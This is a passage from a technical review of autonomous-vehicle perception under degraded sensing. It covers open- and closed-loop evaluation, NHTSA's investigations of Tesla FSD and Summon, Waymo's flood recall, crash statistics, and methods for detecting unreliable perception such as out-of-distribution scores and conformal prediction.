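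Like most single-frame scores, the share of detections kept does not show how misses are spread over time. At five point clouds a second, a parked car missing from 3% of them could vanish nine times a minute for 0.2 seconds each time, or once a minute for nearly two seconds, long enough for the test car to travel 10 m. In the successful runs, the LiDAR stack detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m, so average coverage near the car was also high. But Lambertenghi and colleagues did not measure the flicker, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

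### How much the street test can show

Each combination was run roughly once, so chance could explain some of the contrasts. A second run might have succeeded with mild thinning or failed with stronger thinning. A stack that sometimes fails on clean data would produce similarly unexpected results.

The lack of repeats also makes the zero overlap between the worst-five lists weaker evidence than it seems. After a single run, a camera combination's failure rate can only be 0 or 100%. More than 30 combinations failed and so tie for worst, which means the list of five depends on how one breaks the tie.

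The order of testing may understate how useful recordings are. The team tried weak levels only after a failure at a stronger one, so the data seem to lack many mild combinations that would have had small errors on the recording and passed on the road. Including them would probably have raised both correlations.

Some of the apparent damage from altered images may be how the network normally drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to a change of white balance that hardly affected steering on the recording, although the car strayed from its reference path by 1.02 m on average when the network was driving. But the same network strayed by 1.18 m with unaltered images in a separate test over the full street.

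Many realistic weather simulations were also too slow to run while the car was driving. One snow model needed about 36 seconds to process a single point cloud, and the limit was 0.2 seconds. The team replaced several of the LiDAR models with faster approximations. It did not test camera fog while driving because the program took 0.29 seconds per image, and the limit was 0.033 seconds.

The two systems are also far from current practice. The camera network is much simpler than today's end-to-end models. The LiDAR detector is not learned, so its failures are weak evidence of how CenterPoint or BEVFusion would affect a planner. The car never exceeded 20 km/h, and the camera network was tested on the same street where it was trained. Tests on one street can show that a ranking made on recordings can fail, but not how often it fails for modern systems.

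### Which perception errors cause collisions

A simulator allows far more repeats. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the automated car had to find a gap between them. In about half of the runs, a program falsified the list of objects before it reached the controller, for example by deleting a car.

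About 1% of the runs without such errors ended in a collision. The table compares the odds of a collision with the odds in those runs.

| Injected error | Odds of collision, relative to none |
|---|---|
| One car missing | 5.2 |
| Part of the view missing | 4.9 |
| All positions rotated around the car | 2.5 |
| One non-existent car added | 2.2 |
| Information delayed | 1.8 |
| All distances scaled up or down | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

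The direction of an error mattered more than its size. Rotating all positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but rotating them 25° to the left had no significant effect. An open-loop measure of position error would score both rotations the same. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the junction and the direction of traffic. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect on collisions, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

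The experiments also compared intermittent errors with lasting ones. In the intermittent runs, the program chose at random in every cycle, about 70 times a second, whether to falsify the data. In the lasting runs, it chose once at the start and kept that choice. For a given probability, both methods falsify the same share of the data on average. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and lasting errors by 3.9, which suggests that a car missing from the data for several seconds is more dangerous than one that rapidly disappears and reappears.

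This does not contradict the flicker hypothesis for the street test, because the simulated controller only chose when to cross, without steering around anything, and received new data 14 times as often as the LiDAR stack. The simple setup is also the main limit of these results. They cover one junction and one controller, and the injected errors were made up rather than taken from a real detector in bad weather.

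### Do better open-loop scores help?

Newer end-to-end models allow a broader comparison, although mostly with clean sensors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores of models tested both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Among seven models, UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 m) but the second-worst driving score (37.7). The best driving score (65.9) belonged to Hydra-NeXt, which had an error of 0.92 m.

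Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the models' errors and their driving performance, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. However, the seven pairs of scores they list give −0.14. Both correlations are weak, but seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, checks whether a planned path would be safe instead of only measuring its distance from the human driver's. Its basic score is

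PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a serious violation of either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC rewards keeping enough time before a possible collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route. The other road users still follow their recorded paths, and the test covers only a single four-second plan.

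Among eight models, this NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score in Bench2Drive. That is a large improvement, but the eight include older models that do badly on both tests. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation was 0.60. NAVSIM is therefore less useful for choosing between two good models than the overall correlation suggests.

The most striking difference in rank was SafeDrive's, which placed third of the eight in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. It had the best collision score on recordings but made less progress than the leading models, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank in Bench2Drive to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. A passenger may want slow driving in bad weather, so the difference depends partly on what counts as good driving.

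*DriveE2E* (2025) found a similar pattern with five models in simulated scenes based on real traffic. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and drove worst. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, but UniAD drove best. Tests on recordings may therefore be enough to reject a very poor model but not to identify the best one. They also seem more reliable for comparing versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo's research, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together as models in one family got larger, and note that this relationship does not hold between different designs.

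Aich and colleagues tried to improve the open-loop score by giving more weight to moments when the network is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same input, each time with random parts switched off, and calculate the variance u of its predictions. They multiply each error by u raised to a power γ. If the predictions vary more at a busy crossing than on an empty road, an error at the crossing counts for more.

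A score that combines several error measures with tuned weights correlated over 13% more strongly with driving results in CARLA than earlier open-loop scores did. The gain was larger with a small radio-controlled car on real pavements. Part of the gain may come from tuning the weights.

### Open-loop tests with damaged sensors

Open-loop tests can be especially misleading about damaged cameras. Wang and colleagues recount that a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration once matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes. Such a network would be just as accurate with every lens covered, because it never used the images. Like the language models that answered questions about black pictures, it would appear robust to camera damage, even though it could not drive.

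*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that driving models based on vision-language models withstand most sensor corruptions better than other driving models. But it scores predicted paths on recordings, so some of that advantage could come from relying less on the images. A model would have more trouble doing well this way in the closed-loop test by Tao and colleagues, which showed the benefit of weighting sensors by reliability. In that test, the model had to drive each route with the same kinds of sensor damage from start to finish.

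Closed-loop scores also need checking. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found several programming errors in Bench2Drive's comfort measure, which also splits the drive into segments in a way that rewards standing still. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. The correlation fell to 0.06 with a corrected version that splits the drive into segments by distance. Under the original version, a car that stopped in the road because it could no longer see would have scored well for comfort.

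## What do tests and crashes of production vehicles show?

Most systems discussed so far are research models. Cars on sale also use learned perception, often for automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver does not react to an obstacle. Testers can evaluate such a car without access to its software by driving it towards a dummy on a closed track and seeing whether it stops.

### Track tests in rain and darkness

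AAA, the American motoring federation, tested emergency braking and lane keeping in simulated rain in 2021. Its engineers sprayed water over the windscreen in front of the camera and drove towards a stationary dummy car. The runs ended in a collision 17% of the time at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% of the time at 35 mph (56 km/h). A car needs about twice the distance to stop from the higher speed, so it has less room to make up for a late detection. In the lane-keeping tests, the cars left their lane in 69% of runs. The spray covered only the windscreen, so the tests did not measure the effect of drops in the air ahead.

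In AAA's 2019 tests, four saloon cars travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) in daylight avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. None of the cars reacted to the dummy at night.

Some newer cars do much better. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published night tests of three 2023 models driven toward a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy only once, while the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 each hit it in more than 80% of runs. IIHS also varied the dummy's clothing, and warned that reflective strips, which help drivers notice pedestrians, can make pedestrians harder for some braking systems to detect. This looks more like distribution shift than degraded sensing. The strips send more light to the camera, but a few bright bands moving in the dark may not resemble the pedestrians in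 the training data. IIHS did not have access to the networks, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Emergency braking activates only at the last moment. A system that steers and brakes for a whole trip must also detect worsening visibility and warn the driver in time. The largest US investigation of degraded sensing in production cars concerns this requirement.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

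On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and includes nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the person killed was a pedestrian.

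FSD has a system that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor. NHTSA alleges that this system fails to detect the problem and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

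The time needed for a useful warning depends on speed. A driver who reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a m/s² from a speed v covers a distance

d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 110 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance is about 113 m. The warning must therefore come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who is distracted or on a wet road needs more time. If the driver and cameras can make out a stopped car only from 60 m away, and the driver has to brake, the car should go no faster than about 73 km/h with the same reaction time and braking.

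The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents. If any of those cars had the update, their crashes would be better evidence of its effect than Tesla's estimate of what different software would have done.

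The list of nine may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

None of this is a finding of defect. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, describes an engineering analysis as a step NHTSA must take before it can seek a recall, but the agency can close the analysis without further action.

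### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter defines reduced visibility as airborne material or light sources that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure settings may correct for some bright light. The nine crashes, which involve glare, fog and airborne dust, therefore provide little evidence of how well FSD drives at night or in ordinary rain.

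Several of NHTSA's requests would let it measure the warning system directly. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked how often each of two versions of the detector was right, raised a false alarm, or missed a degraded view. Finally, it asked for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which are needed for a speed calculation like the one above.

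NHTSA also asked for the studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. There may be a good reason for the change, since drivers may learn to ignore alerts that sound too often, but a driver who is looking away will probably miss a silent one. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and asked whether each implies that the system can do more than it can.

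Press coverage concentrated on "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already given to NHTSA. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and requested related messages and test records. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches situations that cameras miss. This may be right, but the document is not public, and the inference rests on little more than its title. Even if the inference is correct, the alleged defect would still concern how the car detects poor visibility and warns the driver. A camera-only car could satisfy NHTSA on that point if it recognised glare early and handed control to the driver in time.

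Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline to 23 September. The eight include requests for the details of each crash, the "Radar Saves Us" material, Tesla's own tests, the list of driver alerts, and the changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Tesla can request confidential treatment for business information, so much of its reply may never become public.

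As of December 2026, neither a recall nor the end of the investigation seems to have been announced. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash that October, treats the investigation as ongoing. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes 18 months, so this one would end around September 2027.

### The driver as a backup

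Tesla's FSD depends on a driver who can take over, so a camera inside the cabin checks that the driver is watching the road. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate when the lighting is poor, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Other checks, such as sensing hands on the wheel, may still apply. But a low sun could weaken both the driving system and the cabin camera's check on the driver, because it can impair the outside cameras and make the driver put on sunglasses.

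The October crash shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed. They might be able to learn from the car's data logs what the system was doing.

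### Snow on the cameras at parking speed

Another NHTSA case involves blocked cameras more directly. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature drives a car slowly across a car park while its owner watches from a phone. *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (NHTSA, 2026) reports 97 crashes, almost all with minor damage and none with injuries. In two of them, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. Neither owner stopped the car, even though the phone showed the obstructed view.

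On 15 January 2025, nine days after the investigation opened, Tesla released updates to improve blockage detection. It released two more that month to reduce the number of blockages missed because of snow or condensation. NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. The agency said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

NHTSA reports that only a fraction of 1% of millions of Summon sessions led to an incident. That is an average over all sessions, and the rate in snow could be much higher. For illustration, suppose that 2,000 of 2 million sessions took place with snow on the cameras. The 97 crashes would make the overall rate about 1 in 20,000, but two crashes in the snowy sessions would make their rate 1 in 1,000, about 20 times higher. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the real rate for snowy sessions, because the number of them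 is not public.

### A driverless car on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, then drove into the water and was swept away (The Washington Times, 2026). No one was hurt. Waymo recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems in up to 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

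The recall documents attribute the problem to the vehicle's response to the water. On faster roads, according to the passage quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a Waymo "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. A higher mAP for water detection would not fix this by itself. Slowing down is reasonable for a shallow puddle, but it is difficult to tell a puddle from a flood because the difference is depth, and cameras and LiDAR mostly measure the water's surface.

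Waymo made its first operational changes on the day of the incident, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It tightened its weather restrictions, updated its maps, and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur. It also halted service in San Antonio. Electrek (2026) reported in May that the company expected to resume service there after reviewing its flood procedures. At that point, Waymo was still working on additional software safeguards.

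In effect, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain. This can protect people immediately, but only if Waymo knows where water will collect. If a flood occurred in an unexpected place, safety would still depend on the software.

Recalls like these are software or operational changes, so a company can apply them to a whole fleet quickly. Digital Trends notes that a high completion rate shows only that the cars received an update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of cars that had already received it.

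### Crash statistics by light and weather

Individual cases can reveal how a system fails, but not how often. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, with two exceptions. Their odds were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and about twice as high when turning.

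The dawn and dusk result is often taken to mean that automated vehicles are five times as dangerous in low light. But the comparison is between sets of crashes, and such data cannot give a crash rate without the distance driven in each condition. Suppose automated vehicles did 10% of their driving at dawn and dusk, while people did 2%. If both crashed equally often per kilometre in every kind of light, the odds ratio would be

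(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) = 5.4

Their driving patterns probably don't differ that much, and a low sun could plausibly cause problems for cameras, so the result may well reflect a real weakness. The size of the effect is much less certain. The data also combine driverless prototypes with supervised cars, though the two groups have different sensors and backups, and the data predate most of today's robotaxi fleet.

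Newer fleet data have a better denominator for calculating crash rates. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with human crash rates in the same cities, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It reports results by crash type, such as collisions at junctions, but not separately for rain, fog or darkness. Most of the miles were in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it almost never snows. So although the study is good evidence about Waymo's service in those cities, it is weak evidence of how the sensors would perform in a northern winter.

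Pausing in bad weather also affects such comparisons. Suppose people do 10% of their driving in heavy rain and crash three times as often there as in dry weather. With the dry rate set at 1, their average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

A robotaxi fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers in each condition, but stops running in heavy rain, has an average crash rate of 1.0 and appears 17% safer than they are. Its passengers avoid the risk of a robotaxi crash in the rain, though some will travel in another car instead. We can't infer from the lower average how the robotaxis would handle heavy rain.

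Tesla's figures have a similar problem. The 3.2 million vehicles in the visibility investigation are all the US Teslas that have ever had FSD activated, even if their owners no longer use it. Dividing nine crashes by that number would not give a meaningful risk. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate in fog.

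The crash counts are uneven too. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but the threshold is lower for driverless systems than for driver assistance, so a minor bump may count for a Waymo but not for a Tesla with a driver. Manufacturers may also never learn of some crashes. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated pipeline receives no data when a crash disables the car's communication equipment, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The records may therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

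Redactions further limit outside analysis. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) highlighted three deaths in NHTSA filings and how little the public can learn from the redacted records. To determine whether visibility contributed to a crash, an investigator needs the weather, the camera footage and the timing of any alerts. The July letter requests the footage and alerts from Tesla for each crash it covers, but these are among the answers postponed to September.

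## Can a system detect that its own perception has become unreliable?

A car can slow down or warn its driver about poor perception only after its software has detected the problem. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's cars did this too late or not at all. Software can check for poor perception in three ways. Sensor-health checks look for faults in a sensor or its data. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. Uncertainty estimates indicate how wrong a particular prediction might be. Each method can miss a problem that another catches.

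| Situation | Sensor-health check | Out-of-distribution detection | Prediction uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera keeps repeating its last good image | Detects the repeated image | No alarm, because the street looks familiar | Probably low |
| A cow stands on a motorway in clear daylight | No alarm, because the camera works | Can flag the animal | Low if the network confidently mistakes the cow for something else |
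| A parked car half hides a pedestrian at dusk | No alarm | No alarm if the training data contain many such scenes | High |

### Checking the sensor

The simplest checks don't require a learned model. Timestamps reveal late or missing data. Noise makes live images differ slightly even when the car is stationary, so two identical images in a row suggest a frozen camera. To detect blur, software measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, because sharp images have stronger edges. A large share of pixels at maximum brightness suggests glare. A patch that stays the same while the rest of the image moves suggests mud.

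These checks can wrongly flag a clear image as degraded when the scene has little detail. A clean camera facing a blank tunnel wall records few edges, just as a dirty camera would. Comparing cameras with overlapping views helps tell the two cases apart, unless fog affects all the cameras.

### Scoring unfamiliar input

A classifier computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

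p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The easiest way to detect unfamiliar input is to raise an alarm when the largest probability is low. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the logits for pedestrian, car and cyclist are 10, 5 and 5 for one image and 4, −1 and −1 for another. Softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 98.7% in both. The energy score also reflects how large the logits are:

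E = −log Σ exp(z_j)

The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −4.0 for the second. Familiar images tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy, so a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image. However, some unfamiliar images also produce large logits.

Another method measures distance in feature space. An engineer runs the training images through the network and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features for each class. For a new image with features f, the squared distance to a class is

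D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The software raises an alarm if even the nearest class is far away. The distance uses the covariance to adjust for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance, D², when a feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10. The method cannot detect a change in the image that leaves the features the same.

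A system can check for unfamiliar images using a network trained to compress normal images into a short code and then rebuild them. The network learns to rebuild normal images well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, suggests something unfamiliar. Dense fog can defeat this method because a nearly uniform grey image is easy to rebuild and may produce a lower error than a clear, detailed street.

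A good test result mainly shows that a detector can handle the kinds of problem in its test data. The detector in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is trained on street scenes with unrelated objects pasted in at random. Its five test sets contain animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. High scores on them would be good evidence that it can find strange objects, but little evidence that it can recognise fog or a failing camera.

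### Estimating uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose four networks give an average probability of 50% that a shape is a pedestrian. If each gives 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the training data were not enough to determine the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Ensembles take a lot of computation because several networks have to process every frame. The networks can also all make the same mistake, since they usually learn from the same data.

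A cheaper method trains one network to predict the size of its own error. For an error e and a predicted variance V, the training penalty is

½ · (e²/V + log V)

A large predicted variance V reduces the penalty for a large error but adds a penalty of its own, so the total is smallest when V equals the squared error. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the edges of bounding boxes. It cites earlier work in which the predicted uncertainty rose with distance, occlusion and poor image quality, although the raw values usually needed correction.

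The fusion model VG-SAF, which gives less weight to unreliable camera and LiDAR data, uses a similar estimate. For each of 13 faults, Tao and colleagues measured how much the model's uncertainty rose on the most severe third of examples, ranked by average damage across the input.

| Fault | Severity | Uncertainty relative to clean input |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR signal lost | 100% | 57.9× |
| Camera signal lost | 100% | 37.5× |
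| LiDAR sector blocked | 64% | 37.7× |
| Mud on the lens | 59% | 11.8× |
| Low light | 60% | 7.1× |
| False LiDAR points from dust | 18% | 3.2× |
| Colour shift | 11% | 1.1× |

Uncertainty rose by a factor of at least 3.2 for every fault except colour shift. Tao and colleagues suspect that their network's features are insensitive to colour changes, but colour shift was also the mildest fault, with a severity of 11%. They train camera uncertainty to grow by a factor of exp(3M), where M is the severity, so the target for colour shift was only about 1.4. The response was weaker than intended, but the shortfall looks larger in the table than it was.

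The weak response of the network's uncertainty to colour shift does no harm if the shift also has little effect on the planned path, but it would be dangerous if the shift changed how the network reads a traffic light. Tao and colleagues recommend driving tests for each fault to find out which is the case. They also suggest a separate detector that examines the input, and an external sensor-health signal for complete outages.

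### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and an engineer wants intervals that contain the true distance 90% of the time. The engineer runs the network on a calibration set of 99 labelled examples that it did not train on, then sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, every new estimate gets an interval of ±0.8 m.

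This works because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. In general, for a chosen miss rate α,

P(the interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any network, although a bad network gets wide intervals. It requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and new examples would not change their joint distribution. Fog breaks this condition. If it makes large errors more common, a new error is more likely to exceed most of the calibration errors, and fewer than 90% of the intervals contain the true distance.

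The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose the intervals contain the true distance 92% of the time by day and 52% of the time at night. If 5% of driving is at night, the overall rate is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The coverage guarantee holds even though nearly half the intervals fail at night. If half the driving is at night, overall coverage falls to 72%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also describes coverage dropping below its target when harder conditions become more common. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), changing only the mix of classes in the test data broke the guarantee. Collecting a new calibration set for each setting can restore it, but the car must then identify which setting it is in.

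Ries and colleagues applied the method to bounding boxes in driving images. They allowed a 10% miss rate for each of a box's four edges, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box was only 60%. Actual coverage was 75% on KITTI, 74% on BDD100K and 72% on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The detector they tested on CODA had trained on BDD100K, but they appear to have calibrated the intervals on other CODA images. The 72% is therefore not evidence that the guarantee would hold if the intervals were calibrated on ordinary road scenes and then used on unusual ones.

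Making the intervals wider for uncertain predictions raised the overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones on CODA from 45% to 51%, while the share of true boxes they contained fell only from 72% to 70%. But these conformal intervals surround boxes that the detector has already found, so they give no warning about a pedestrian it has missed.

### How to score a detector of unreliable perception

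The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A car also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs above that threshold. Many papers report this rate at the threshold that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, as the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines it. The welding paper *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Both papers call the result the false positive rate at 95%, so figures reported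 under that name may not be comparable.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a poor false-alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems rather than cars, found this for several methods, including feature distance. For eight of its nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate. AUROC was therefore a reasonable way to choose between detectors there, but not to judge whether the best one was good enough to use.

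Calibration error measures whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. An engineer sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and N is the total. Suppose 800 predictions have 95% confidence and are right 93% of the time, while 200 have 60% confidence and are right 40% of the time. The calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percentage points. Halving every confidence value would make calibration much worse but leave AUROC unchanged, because the predictions would still be ranked in the same order.

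### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous frames but also flags 5% of safe ones. In a million frames it produces:

| | Dangerous frames | Safe frames |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 527. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Yet if the scores for safe and dangerous frames follow normal distributions with equal variance, the detector's AUROC is 0.99, which would look excellent in a paper.

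For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of dangerous or unfamiliar examples than a normal drive does, so the share of correct alarms on a test set can greatly overstate the share in normal driving.

### Combining frames over time

The car can wait for several suspicious frames before it reacts. Suppose it raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least five of the last ten frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm in ten safe frames is about 0.006%, compared with 40% if a single flagged frame triggers the alarm. Ten dangerous frames almost always trigger it. If 1 in 10,000 ten-frame windows is dangerous, about 61% of alarms are correct.

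But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A wet road that reflects the sky may trigger the detector in every frame for a minute, and the five-in-ten rule would filter out none of those alarms. If all the false alarms came in such long runs, the car would still spend about 5% of its safe driving time under a false alarm. Combining frames also cannot help with a fault that the detector does not respond to.

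Waiting for five frames at ten frames per second also delays the alarm by half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m. A danger that appears in only three frames never triggers the alarm.

A method called CUSUM adds up evidence instead of counting flags:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(g(x_t) / f(x_t)))

Here f(x) is how likely a measurement x is under normal conditions, and g(x) is how likely it is after a change. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold, so one very suspicious frame can outweigh several mildly suspicious ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this method to forecasts of how other vehicles will move. When the method was given an exact description of the change in advance, it took 8.2 time steps to detect it, with an AUROC of 0.95. Without that description, it took 12.4 steps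 and the AUROC fell to 0.895, although the false-alarm rate stayed stable. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h would go another 6 m before the alarm.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether an end-to-end driving model's planned path will lead to a collision or a missed stop signal within three seconds. A simpler driving program takes over when enough recent frames indicate a hazard, or when the car has stalled. The end-to-end model regains control only after an unbroken run of safe frames, which stops control from switching back and forth.

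In simulations with three end-to-end models, the system prevented 64% of traffic violations and collisions. Its takeover decisions scored 0.899 on F₃, which combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight. A system that caught 95% of hazards would get about that score even if 40% of its takeovers were unnecessary. The simulated routes contain many staged hazards, so a larger share of takeovers would probably be unnecessary in ordinary driving. Like the driving model, the monitor locates other road users from camera images, so mud that hides a pedestrian from the driving model could also hide the pedestrian from the monitor.

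### What the car should do after an alarm

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much a false one costs. If p is the probability that the alarm is right, reacting is worthwhile when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a needless reaction

If an alarm is right once in 527 times, reacting to it is worthwhile only if a correct reaction prevents at least 526 times as much harm as a needless one causes. Such an alarm might justify easing off the accelerator, but probably not an emergency stop on a motorway.

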